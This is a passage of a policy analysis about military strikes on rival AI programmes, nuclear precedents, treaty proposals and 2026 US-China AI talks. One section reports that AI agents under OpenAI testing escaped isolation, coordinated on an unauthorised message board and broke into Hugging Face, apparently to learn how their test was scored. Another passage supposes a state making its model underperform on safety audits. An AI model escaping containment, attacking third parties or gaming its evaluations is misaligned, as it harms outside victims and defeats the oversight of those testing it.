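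Israel's destruction of Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 is the most disputed case. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during the 1991 war with Iraq, thanked the Israeli pilots for making his job easier. But Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, a history that draws on new Iraqi sources, concludes that the raid started the kind of programme it was meant to prevent. Iraq had wanted the reactor mainly to learn skills it could use later, and international inspectors were monitoring it. After the raid, Saddam Hussein began a secret weapons programme. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* reports that he committed ten times as many scientists and ten times as much money. The new programme was very inefficient and, without the reactor, had to take a slower technical route, yet within a decade Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapon.

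Nobody knows how soon Iraq would have had a bomb without the raid. Saddam might have begun a weapons programme anyway, and he would have had a reactor to help him. But what happened over the next ten years depended more on the Iraqi government's decisions than on what the raid destroyed, so an attacker who counted only destroyed buildings would have badly misjudged the result.

Stopping the new programme took a much larger war. American aircraft hit many Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991, but others survived, partly because the United States did not know about them. Iraq's defeat then allowed United Nations inspectors to search the country and dismantle what was left. No government could expect that kind of access to China or the United States after an air strike.

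Israel's attack on Syria in September 2007 was probably the clearest success. It destroyed a single reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help and had not yet started running. Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more.

Stuxnet, a malicious program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium. It made them spin at harmful speeds while their operators saw normal readings, and Iran had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges. Security researchers discovered the program in 2010, after it had spread to computers outside the enrichment plant. Iran did not respond with open military force, which somewhat supports Stokes's guess that a state might tolerate cyber sabotage.

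In June 2025 Israel began a far larger campaign of air strikes on Iran, and the United States joined in by bombing three nuclear sites. A leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months, but the Pentagon later said the delay was up to two years. Inspectors lost track of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. *Israel’s preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear* (Chellaney, 2025) warned during the first week that the campaign might make an Iranian bomb inevitable. Attacks on Iran resumed in 2026, so the first campaign had not settled the dispute.

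Braut-Hegghammer suggests an explanation for these differences in the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*. A state that has barely started may decide that rebuilding would cost too much. A state that has mastered the technology can rebuild quickly, has more invested in finishing, and may speed up. For states in between, an attack could either slow the programme or accelerate it. She offers this as a hypothesis, and a handful of cases cannot prove it. If it is right, an AI programme near maturity would be among the worst targets, because its developers would already know almost everything they needed to know.

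### How Washington decided not to attack China's bomb programme

American officials spent almost two years considering an attack on China's nuclear programme and then let China test its bomb. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs the debate from declassified documents.

Mao Zedong had ordered China's nuclear weapons programme in January 1955, and the Soviet Union had helped until relations began to break down in 1959. One adviser recalled that President Kennedy thought a Chinese test might be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". In January 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the CIA that Kennedy found the prospect intolerable and wanted the United States to be ready to act unless China agreed to stop.

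That April, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, listed options ranging from propaganda and diplomatic pressure to a blockade, sabotage, conventional bombing and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. General Curtis LeMay, their acting chairman, called open force unrealistic. China might sign a ban on nuclear tests under pressure and then break it, and an American attack could bring retaliation and a wider war. The chiefs thought Soviet cooperation might determine whether the dispute escalated or China quickly gave in.

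Kennedy therefore tried to get Soviet help. Bundy raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in May 1963, but Dobrynin turned the conversation to an American plan for a shared NATO nuclear force, which would have given West Germany a role in decisions on nuclear weapons. Kennedy was willing to consider dropping that plan in return for Soviet help, although his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, objected. In July Kennedy sent Averell Harriman to Moscow to negotiate a test ban and to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's programme or accept American action against it.

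Khrushchev refused to discuss it. He said that China would become "more restrained" once it had the bomb, because countries without nuclear weapons shouted the loudest. Joining the United States against another communist state would also have been politically very awkward for him. A Chinese delegation had just broken off talks in Moscow, possibly because Harriman was there.

Washington then looked at acting without the Soviets. Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's president, proposed in September that Taiwanese commandos use American transport to reach the nuclear sites and attack them. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly that far into China without being shot down. He did not want another Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961. By December the Joint Chiefs had a plan for conventional air strikes, but it needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack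 on the same sites instead.

Until then nobody had analysed in detail how much a Chinese bomb would matter. Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, concluded in October 1963 that it would not change the military balance in Asia. He reasoned that China was within range of American weapons and could not hit the United States in return, so it would be very unlikely to use a bomb unless under serious attack. He thought China might gain some political influence over its neighbours, which the United States could offset by reassuring them.

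In April 1964 he completed a second study, on the attack itself. The main benefit of an attack would be to remove a reason for India, and perhaps Japan, to build nuclear weapons. But the Americans might not know where all the important sites were. Even a successful attack would delay the programme by "perhaps four or five years", after which China would probably have rebuilt underground with better air defences. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. A team of 100 saboteurs could badly damage a plant but not completely destroy it.

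Bundy thought this line of analysis played down the political effects of a Chinese bomb. But on 15 September 1964 he, Rusk, the defence secretary and the head of the CIA agreed that a Chinese test would be better than "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". President Johnson, who was weeks away from an election and running as the candidate of peace, approved the decision the same day. Bundy approached Dobrynin once more, but Dobrynin took a Chinese bomb for granted and said it would have no importance against either superpower.

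American intelligence had meanwhile misunderstood the programme. Analysts expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, and had wrongly identified a plant at Baotou as the reactor that would make it. The bomb used uranium, and the enrichment plant at Lanzhou, which they thought was behind schedule, had produced its first weapons-grade material in January 1964. A successful raid on Baotou could therefore have missed the plant that was enriching the uranium. On 15 October 1964, the day before China exploded its bomb, the CIA's scientists predicted a test within six to eight months.

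China behaved cautiously, as Robert Johnson had predicted, and promised never to use nuclear weapons first. George Rathjens, an arms control official, criticised Johnson for giving too little weight to the effect on other countries, and India did test a nuclear device ten years after China's first test. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) collects documents showing that military and covert planning went well beyond talk, although Bundy later described the discussions of an attack as just that.

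In 1964 the Americans could tolerate a Chinese bomb because their own arsenal was vastly larger. A government thinking of attacking an AI programme would not have that reassurance, because the first state to reach AGI might be able to disarm its rival. But China could not strike American cities in 1964, and today either country could destroy the other's. An attack now could therefore achieve more, but it could also bring worse retaliation. Whether the threat is a bomb or AGI, a government needs someone to question how much it matters before planning an attack. Kennedy had called the Chinese bomb intolerable months before Robert Johnson finished his study, and Kennedy probably never saw it.

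### What destroying data centres would achieve

A strike on a data centre destroys chips, cooling equipment and power supplies, and wastes the months that went into building them. But the researchers' knowledge survives. Developers also save copies of the model's weights at intervals during training so that they can restart after a fault. If they keep a copy at another site, they can resume the run there.

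A simple calculation shows why this makes timing important. Suppose that the rival is T months from AGI and an attack destroys a share f of its chips. Its research slows in proportion, and it needs R months to replace them. If it can finish before the replacements arrive, the remaining work takes T/(1 − f) months, so the delay is

T × f/(1 − f) months.

Otherwise, the rival loses a share f of its work for R months, which delays it by f × R months. The table assumes that R is 16 months, which would normally be very fast for building a large data centre.

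| Rival's remaining time before the attack | Delay if half the chips are lost | Delay if 90% of the chips are lost |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 8 months | 14.4 months |
| 12 months | 8 months | 14.4 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 14.4 months |
| 3 months | 3 months | 14.4 months |
| 1 month | 1 month | 9 months |
| None | None | None |

Destroying half of a rival's chips causes less and less delay once the rival is within eight months of finishing. To delay a nearly complete programme by much, the attacker has to find and destroy almost everything. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, noted that Israel had succeeded in Iraq and Syria because each country had concentrated its programme at one site. Iran had spread its facilities out, might have had secret ones, and had people who could rebuild them fairly quickly. China and the United States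 have many more data centres than Iran had nuclear sites.

The real delay could be longer than in the table if the rival's final training run needed one very large site that no other could replace. It could be shorter if better algorithms let the rival finish training with its remaining chips. Once the rival had AGI, an attack could still reduce the number of copies the rival could run. That might matter a great deal in a war, but the rival would still have AGI.

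The rival's reaction could cancel out the delay, as Iraq's might have done after Osirak. Suppose that a rival 24 months from AGI loses half its chips in an attack and takes 16 months to replace them. Working at half its usual pace, it does eight months' work in that time. Its government responds to the attack with a crash programme that doubles the usual pace once the chips have been replaced, so the remaining 16 months' work takes eight months. The rival reaches AGI after 24 months, as it would have done without the attack.

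Attacks can also frighten off a target's suppliers. France refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme after the Osirak raid. An American strike on China would probably have less effect on suppliers, because American export controls already cut China off from the best chips. A Chinese strike on American data centres might make suppliers more willing to help the United States, since the firms that make chips and chipmaking machines are mostly in countries friendly to it.

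Iranian missiles have already hit data centres in wartime, striking sites belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, and knocking some American military capabilities offline, according to TechRadar. TechRadar takes this as a sign that bombing can neutralise AI systems fairly effectively. The strikes are evidence that missiles can interrupt a service that armed forces are using, but an interruption would have to last for months to hold up an AI developer, and TechRadar does not report how long this one lasted.

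### From a strike to a wider war

Past attacks on nuclear programmes seldom led to large wars. The Osirak raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, and Iraq, already at war with Iran, did not retaliate against Israel at the time. But Fuhrmann warns that there were close calls. Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s and called it off at the last minute. The targets that states attacked were also almost all in countries without nuclear weapons. The exception in his survey is Israel's Dimona plant, where Iraqi missiles missed by a wide margin in 1991.

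The threat of retaliation may not prevent an attack. Fuhrmann and Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, studied every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They did not find that fear of military retaliation deterred attackers. States were more likely to attack if they thought the target would use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. In most of these cases the target could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, so the results do not show that China or the United States would be as willing to attack the other. They do suggest that a government that expected a rival's AGI to destroy it might accept very heavy losses to stop the rival.

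The simplest retaliation would be to attack the attacker's data centres. After the Osirak raid, Libya looked for partners to help it bomb Dimona, and Hu Xijin has said that China should respond to an American strike by hitting American data centres. The United States has more AI data centres to lose than China, including some in other countries that host its companies. The exchange could continue after both programmes were damaged, even if some leaders hoped it would stop there. Strikes on data centres in third countries would bring other governments into the conflict, and the side that had lost more would have a reason to continue.

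Taiwan would be an obvious place for the fighting to spread. In 1964, Robert Johnson expected that China might retaliate there if its nuclear plants were attacked. A blockade or an invasion would also cut American companies off from the island's chip factories, which they depend on. China might see that as a fitting response to an attack on its own computing power, especially since export controls already deny it many of the same chips. A strike intended to gain the United States several months could leave its own programme without new chips for years.

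An attack on data centres could also look like an attack on nuclear forces. Robert Johnson warned that China or the Soviet Union might mistake American bombers on their way to nuclear plants deep inside China for the start of a much larger assault. An attacker trying to reach a data centre in the interior today might first have to disable radars and air defences that also protect missiles and command posts. A cyberattack could raise the same fear if it got into networks that carry military communications. The defending government would have to decide quickly whether it was about to lose the ability to retaliate.

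Rendall and colleagues add that secret cyberattacks could leave the target state overconfident. It might enter a confrontation without knowing that its opponent had already compromised its systems, so both sides could expect to win. The opponent could not safely correct this mistake, much as Japan could not safely correct Russia's in 1904.

Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high both under an arrangement like MAIM and under an American national project to develop advanced AI. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but they are plausible because a crisis involving Taiwan or nuclear command systems could lead to a wider war.

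### Intrusions that nobody ordered

A government that discovers an intruder in its best AI laboratory will want to know which rival sent it, but there may be no rival behind it. From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. No government, and apparently no person, had ordered the intrusion. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

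Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out, so it could not have told anyone what had happened before then.

Suppose the victim had been a Chinese laboratory during a crisis over Taiwan. Chinese investigators might have traced hundreds of coordinated attackers to an American company's computers. The American government could truthfully have denied ordering the attack, but it would have had no explanation for it, and China would have had little reason to believe the denial. The channel for AI incidents that Washington announced after talks with China in September 2026 would help only if the officials using it already knew what had happened.

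A government could also mistake sabotage for an accident. TechRadar reports that American companies' models frequently escape testing and attack third parties. The more often this happens, the more easily a government could disguise sabotage as an accident, and the less its rival could trust any explanation.

Long before AI, officials worried that one country might frame another for an attack. In 1965 the US Navy suggested that China might fire missiles at the United States from a submarine so that the Americans would blame the Soviet Union and attack it. Burr and Richelson note that the fear was premature, because China did not test-launch a missile from a submarine until the early 1980s. A hacker could try to provoke a war between two nuclear powers in the same way with much less equipment.

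### What the law allows

The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against one another except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's permission, which China and the United States can each veto. Many lawyers also accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen. The standard for this is named after the Caroline, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A rival does not create such a need by training a model, even a very dangerous one.

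The Security Council unanimously condemned the Osirak raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter, although Israel's defenders argued that it was pre-emptive. Few governments, however, condemned Israel for bombing the Syrian reactor in 2007. President George W. Bush had declined to bomb that reactor himself, partly because he expected "severe blowback" from attacking a sovereign country without warning or a public justification. India held back from attacking Kahuta partly because it feared condemnation. But a statistical study by Fuhrmann and Kreps did not find that this fear generally deterred attackers, so a state could not count on the law to protect its data centres.

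Separate rules govern what an armed force may hit once fighting has begun. A commercial data centre is normally a civilian object, but it can become a lawful target if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A site that hosts an army's planning software might qualify, but one that trains a commercial model probably would not, unless the attacker could show a real link to military operations. Even if the site is a lawful target, the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive, and a large data centre may also serve hospitals, banks and power companies.

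The best argument for allowing earlier action is that the Caroline standard assumes a victim can see an attack coming and still stop it, and a superintelligence might make both impossible. A state that waited until its rival was about to use one could be left with no defence. Nuclear history supports this argument, since Kreps and Fuhrmann found that attacks delayed programmes most successfully at the stage when international law gave them the least support. On this view, the legal test should be whether a state has strong evidence of a grave threat and is about to lose its last effective chance to act, even if the threat is months away.

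But the same rule would let China bomb an American laboratory. It would also be applied by frightened governments, which have been wrong before about how close their rivals were. And a government that passes up its last chance to attack may still be able to avoid the danger by other means. The INSS's *The Begin Doctrine*, an Israeli study of the strikes on Iraq and Syria, lists the loss of less drastic solutions among the drawbacks of attacking, and points out that Libya's nuclear programme ended without a strike.

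In 1964 Robert Johnson thought the world might accept an attack on a state that was openly breaking a worldwide arms control agreement. He doubted that this would help justify an attack on China, which would probably test a bomb before anyone had finished negotiating such an agreement.

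## What agreements have been proposed, and could one be reached in time?

In 1946, the United States proposed the kind of worldwide agreement that Johnson had in mind, but the Soviet Union rejected it, and there was still no such agreement in 1964. The two governments never settled which of them should give something up first. The United States and China would face the same problem if they tried to limit AI, and might have only months to solve it.

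### The Baruch Plan

Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the American proposal to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, starting with the uranium mines, and would license and inspect the rest. Once these controls were working, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of those it had. A state that broke the rules would face swift punishment, and permanent members of the Security Council could not use their veto to escape it.

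Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Every state would first promise not to make or use atomic weapons, and would destroy any it had within three months of the treaty taking effect. Governments would work out inspections afterwards, and the veto would remain.

Both governments faced the commitment problem, and each wanted the other to take the first big risk. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines and laboratories and give up its own project while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some.

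The commission backed the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not go further without Soviet consent, and the talks had failed by 1948. A better sequence of steps might not have saved the talks. Stalin had ordered his crash programme ten months before Baruch spoke, and the United States tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, while the commission was meeting. Neither government stopped work during the talks, so the Soviet Union moved closer to a bomb as they continued.

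### What the AI proposals would limit

In November 2025, MIRI published a draft treaty called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition whose members would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those above 10²². Training GPT-4 took about 20 times the upper limit, so the ban would cover models much weaker than today's best. People could keep using existing models. Members would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made compliance harder to check. If anyone inside or outside the coalition tried to build a superintelligence, members would normally start with measures such as sanctions, and could use sabotage or military force if those failed. MIRI accepts that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

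*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes that AI safety institutes, which test advanced models for governments, audit every project above a compute threshold and have the power to halt development if they judge the risks unacceptable. Governments might sign this more readily than an immediate pause, because development could continue until an institute found a danger. But the leading state would probably reach the trigger for a halt first and have to wait while its rival caught up, so it could lose a seven-month lead in seven months. That would give it a motive to make its model perform badly in the tests. The leading state might also have passed any sensible trigger before the treaty took effect.

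The proposal closest to Baruch's is a shared project. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single international body that would be the only one allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. They would no longer have to race one another, so they could take more time over safety. But the leader would have to share its methods, and perhaps its model weights, with a body that included its rival, so the idea is likely to appeal most to whichever state is behind. The people in charge of the body would also have enormous power.

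Miotti and Wasil (2023) propose a simpler rule in *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. States would ban any model trained with more than an agreed amount of compute and set up an international agency to enforce the cap. A compute limit is easier to write into a treaty than a test of whether a model is dangerous. But better algorithms would weaken a fixed cap, so states would have to keep lowering it, as Yudkowsky wanted, or restrict research too, as MIRI proposes.

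| Proposal | Who must join | Response to a breach | Effect on a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | The United States and China, then other states | Sanctions, then sabotage or force | Both states stop, so the lead stays much as it is |
| Pause triggered by audits | States with advanced AI projects | Safety institutes order a halt | The lead shrinks while the leader waits |
| Shared project | Enough states to enforce a worldwide moratorium | Members act against outside projects | The lead disappears as members share their work |
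| Compute cap | Every state with enough chips to exceed it | A new agency enforces the cap | The lead shrinks in compute but may survive in algorithms |

### Bargaining with a state that has nearly finished

The leader in a race has the most to give up, and the follower has little to offer in return. The follower can promise not to build AGI, but a leader that expects to finish first will not concede much for that promise. The follower can also offer better terms of trade. If the United States were behind, it could relax its chip controls, and if China were behind, it could guarantee supplies of critical raw materials. These offers lose value as the leader gets closer to AGI, because the leader may expect AGI to provide everything the follower could sell. The follower can still disrupt the leader's project, but its ability to do so also declines as the leader nears AGI.

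Delay helps the leader, because if it is three months from AGI, it can win by working through three months of talks. The follower will therefore want work to stop before the talks begin. The leader will worry that the follower would use the time to steal its methods or build data centres. Both will also worry about what happens if the talks fail, since the leader might rush to finish before anyone could attack, and the follower, expecting this, might attack sooner.

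A leader might still accept a halt if it was afraid of what would happen if it continued. In the earlier model, the state close to AGI would gain the remaining 0.9 of the stake by finishing, or half of that, 0.45, by joining a halt. Suppose the leader sees a 20 per cent chance of losing control of its AGI and a 30 per cent chance that the follower would successfully attack the project. It also sees a 15 per cent chance that a third party, such as another state that stole the weights, would deprive it of the benefits. Suppose too that the dangers are independent, and that any one of them would leave the leader with nothing. Continuing is then worth

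0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.85 ≈ 0.43.

The halt is slightly better, although none of these dangers would be enough to justify it alone.

This result depends on whether the halt would hold. If the leader saw a 10 per cent chance that the follower would cheat and finish first, the halt would be worth only about 0.41 to the leader, which should then continue. The follower could offset this risk by offering the leader 53 per cent of the 0.9 instead of half. It would have good reason to do so, since it would get nothing if the leader finished and kept control.

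Fear of losing control of AGI is probably the best basis for a deal, because it gives the leading side a reason to stop that does not depend on trusting anyone. But it works only if that side's government shares the fear. Threats of attack are less reliable. A threatened government might expect that giving in would lead to more threats, and it might prefer to protect its data centres and finish faster.

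A shared fear of third parties has helped rivals agree before. In 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which barred most other states from acquiring nuclear weapons but let the two superpowers keep their own. The United States and China might similarly agree to keep the most capable models away from terrorists and smaller states. Such an agreement might not limit their own race, so it would help only if the leading country thought that finishing its AGI would make theft by a third party much more likely.

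### An exchange in small steps

Baruch and Gromyko disagreed about the order of two large concessions. Smaller concessions might avoid this problem, because the state that goes first would risk less.

Suppose the leader is 4 months from AGI and the follower is 11 months away. They agree to take three-quarters of their AI chips out of use, in two stages. As in the earlier calculation of an attack's effect, research slows in proportion to the chips lost. The table shows how long each state would need to reach AGI with its remaining chips.

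| Step | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agreement | 4 months | 11 months |
| The leader gives up half its chips | 8 months | 11 months |
| The follower gives up half its chips | 8 months | 22 months |
| The leader gives up half of what it has left | 16 months | 22 months |
| The follower gives up half of what it has left | 16 months | 44 months |

The leader can go first because it stays ahead at every step. If the follower refuses to act after the first step, the leader is still three months closer to AGI and can take its chips back. If the leader had given up three-quarters of its chips at once, it would have needed 16 months to reach AGI and the follower only 11, so the follower could have broken its promise and won.

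The follower also gains more time to respond to cheating. At the start, the leader could finish in 4 months, so monthly inspections might leave the follower only 3 months to respond. At the end, the follower would have well over a year. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran used the same idea. American officials estimated that it raised Iran's breakout time, the time needed to make the fuel for a bomb, from two or three months to about a year.

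Inspectors would have to remove the chips, or essential parts of the power supply, and store them where neither state could retrieve them alone. If the chips were only switched off, their owner could switch them on again overnight. The figures also depend on neither state having hidden chips or discovering a much better algorithm.

The exchange becomes harder if it starts late. A leader one month from AGI would be only 4 months away after giving up three-quarters of its chips. To be 16 months away, it would have to give up about 94 per cent of them, and few governments would do that for a rival they feared.

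### How long agreements have taken

| Agreement | Talks began | Text agreed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | October 1958 | July 1963 | Almost 5 years, with a final round of 11 days |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | November 1981 | December 1987 | 6 years |
| Interim nuclear deal with Iran | October 2013 | November 2013 | About 6 weeks, after secret talks |
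| Final nuclear deal with Iran | November 2013 | July 2015 | Almost 20 months |

The test ban negotiations stalled mainly over inspections. Instruments could detect most nuclear explosions in the air from a distance, but it was hard to tell a small underground test from an earthquake. The United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites in the Soviet Union, and Khrushchev would allow only a few visits. When Harriman reached Moscow, the negotiators avoided the problem by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. They started on 15 July 1963 and agreed the text on 25 July.

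That speed had a drawback, because both countries kept testing underground and the nuclear arms race continued. An AI agreement that left out everything hard to verify could fail in the same way, since a state might reach AGI through the omitted work.

The INF Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate a whole class of missiles and allow inspections of each other's bases. The Soviet delegation walked out of the talks in November 1983, when American missiles began to arrive in Western Europe, and did not return to negotiations until 1985. In February 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, stopped insisting that a deal also cover American missile defences. He and President Reagan signed the treaty that December. This last stage took less than ten months because Gorbachev had dropped his demand and the negotiators had already done years of technical work.

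The interim deal with Iran is the most useful precedent for a government that needs an agreement quickly. In 2013 Iran agreed to stop enriching uranium above 5 per cent, dilute or convert its more highly enriched stock and allow inspectors daily access to its enrichment plants. In return, the United States and its partners suspended some sanctions and released $4.2 billion of frozen money in instalments. The deal was to last six months, but the parties extended it until they had finished the full agreement.

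Six weeks still understates the time and preparation the deal required. American and Iranian officials had met secretly in Oman since 2012, and international inspectors already knew Iran's declared sites. The deal also did not take effect until January 2014, eight weeks after the parties agreed on it. Like the final deal that followed, it was a set of political commitments. This spared President Obama a Senate ratification vote but made it easier for a successor to abandon the final deal, as Trump did in 2018.

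### The case for a short freeze

If AGI is less than a year away, two governments starting from nothing are very unlikely to finish a detailed treaty in time. They might manage a renewable three-month freeze. Each would stop its largest training runs, cut power to the sites used for them and admit inspectors. The agreement would not have to define AGI or identify which research was dangerous. Negotiators could work on a longer agreement during the freeze, rather than while their countries raced, as they did in 1946.

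A short freeze also needs less complete verification than a long one. Suppose a state has one month of training left and secretly continues it on some of the chips it was using. It would need a third of those chips to finish within a three-month freeze, but only a twelfth to finish within a year-long one. Verifying even the short freeze could be hard. If the final run used only a tenth of the country's chips, a third of those would be about 3 per cent of the total, so inspectors would have to account for about 97 per cent of all the chips in the country.

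One objection to a freeze is that it lets the other side prepare. In late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear tests while they negotiated, without agreed inspections. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, with little warning, and soon set off the largest bomb in history. President Kennedy complained that it had been preparing secretly during the talks. The Soviets did not break a formal promise, because President Eisenhower had announced at the end of 1959 that the United States no longer considered itself bound. But Americans distrusted unverified pauses for years afterwards.

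During an AI freeze, researchers could keep improving algorithms on paper or with small experiments. The follower could build data centres and try to steal the leader's unfinished model, while the leader could plan how to finish training that model faster. Inspectors could prevent little of this in three months. But if both sides stopped training, these preparations would probably change the balance less than completing AGI would.

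A freeze could also be hard to end. If talks had not finished after three months, the leader might want to resume, and the follower might treat that as the start of a dash to AGI. The agreement could lower this risk by requiring, say, 30 days' notice before either state restarted a large training run. But a leader a week from finishing would still become dangerous as soon as the notice ran out, so the notice would only give the two states time to negotiate or prepare.

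Six weeks of formal talks were enough for Iran because much of the work had already been done. For AI, the equivalent preparation would be a draft text, an agreed list of the largest data centres, and inspectors both governments had already accepted. A state could prepare all of these while its rival was still years from AGI.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In 2026, Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the first two meetings produced mechanisms for trade and investment, a longer trade truce and an agreement to improve communication about the risks of AI.

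Most of what the American and Chinese governments have announced about AI dates from September. He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, and Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, led the first round of AI talks that month, 聯合新聞網 reported. After the two countries' leaders held a summit, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits. Its fact sheet, quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), also announced a channel for reporting incidents but did not define an incident. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). But the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026).

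Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, says the governments have not explained which events would be serious enough to report through the channel, or what kind of notice they would give. Paul Triolo, a China specialist quoted by VOA, the American state broadcaster, said both countries would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents. He suggested that one trigger might be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closed a hospital.

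None of these triggers would cover a successful training run. If a company came within a week of AGI without an accident, its government would have no reason to use the channel.

Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of good practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. Shared testing methods would be useful for a pause triggered by dangerous results, because officials would already know how the other side measured danger, but they would not oblige either side to pause.

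Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), the official Chinese account of the meeting on 19 November, reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. It mentions neither limits on development nor military AI. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without a human involved.

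According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, that understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it would work in practice. If both armed forces followed it, it might reduce the risk of an accidental war, but it would not slow development of the AI they might use. Bessent himself said that the understanding had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories had to keep their lead. The American rule on Chinese access to rented chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met.

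The governments had scheduled another round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網, but neither is known to have announced any results. None of the steps they have announced in 2026 limits how much compute either country may use, which models it may train or how close to AGI it may get.

The governments also disagree about who should set any wider rules. In September a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that China wanted to continue its AI dialogue with the United States and valued a central role for the United Nations, Xinhua's Japanese service reported. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote in a post quoted by Stan that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". In Shenzhen Trump said that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. A treaty centred on an international agency therefore looks unlikely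 while he is in office. A bilateral freeze would avoid the argument over global governance, but he might reject a freeze too.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He told a panel, according to VOA, that the United States has an advantage in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. The United States therefore wants to keep its lead, and China sees no reason to accept second place.

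Small steps can still make later ones easier. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct communications link, and in July they agreed on the test ban. The link limited no weapons, and there is little reason to think it caused the treaty, but it showed that the two governments could settle a practical matter quickly after the crisis.

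### Calls for a slower pace

Some leaders of American AI laboratories want more caution than their government does. On 30 November, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI each published an essay arguing for a more careful approach as AI systems become more capable, according to a Turkish news report, DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*.

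Eight days earlier Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the MAIM proposal and is now Meta's chief AI officer, had published an essay called "Superintelligence is Arriving". He wrote that it was hard to imagine people controlling a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than them, and that researchers would have to leave their "default path". VOA reported that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

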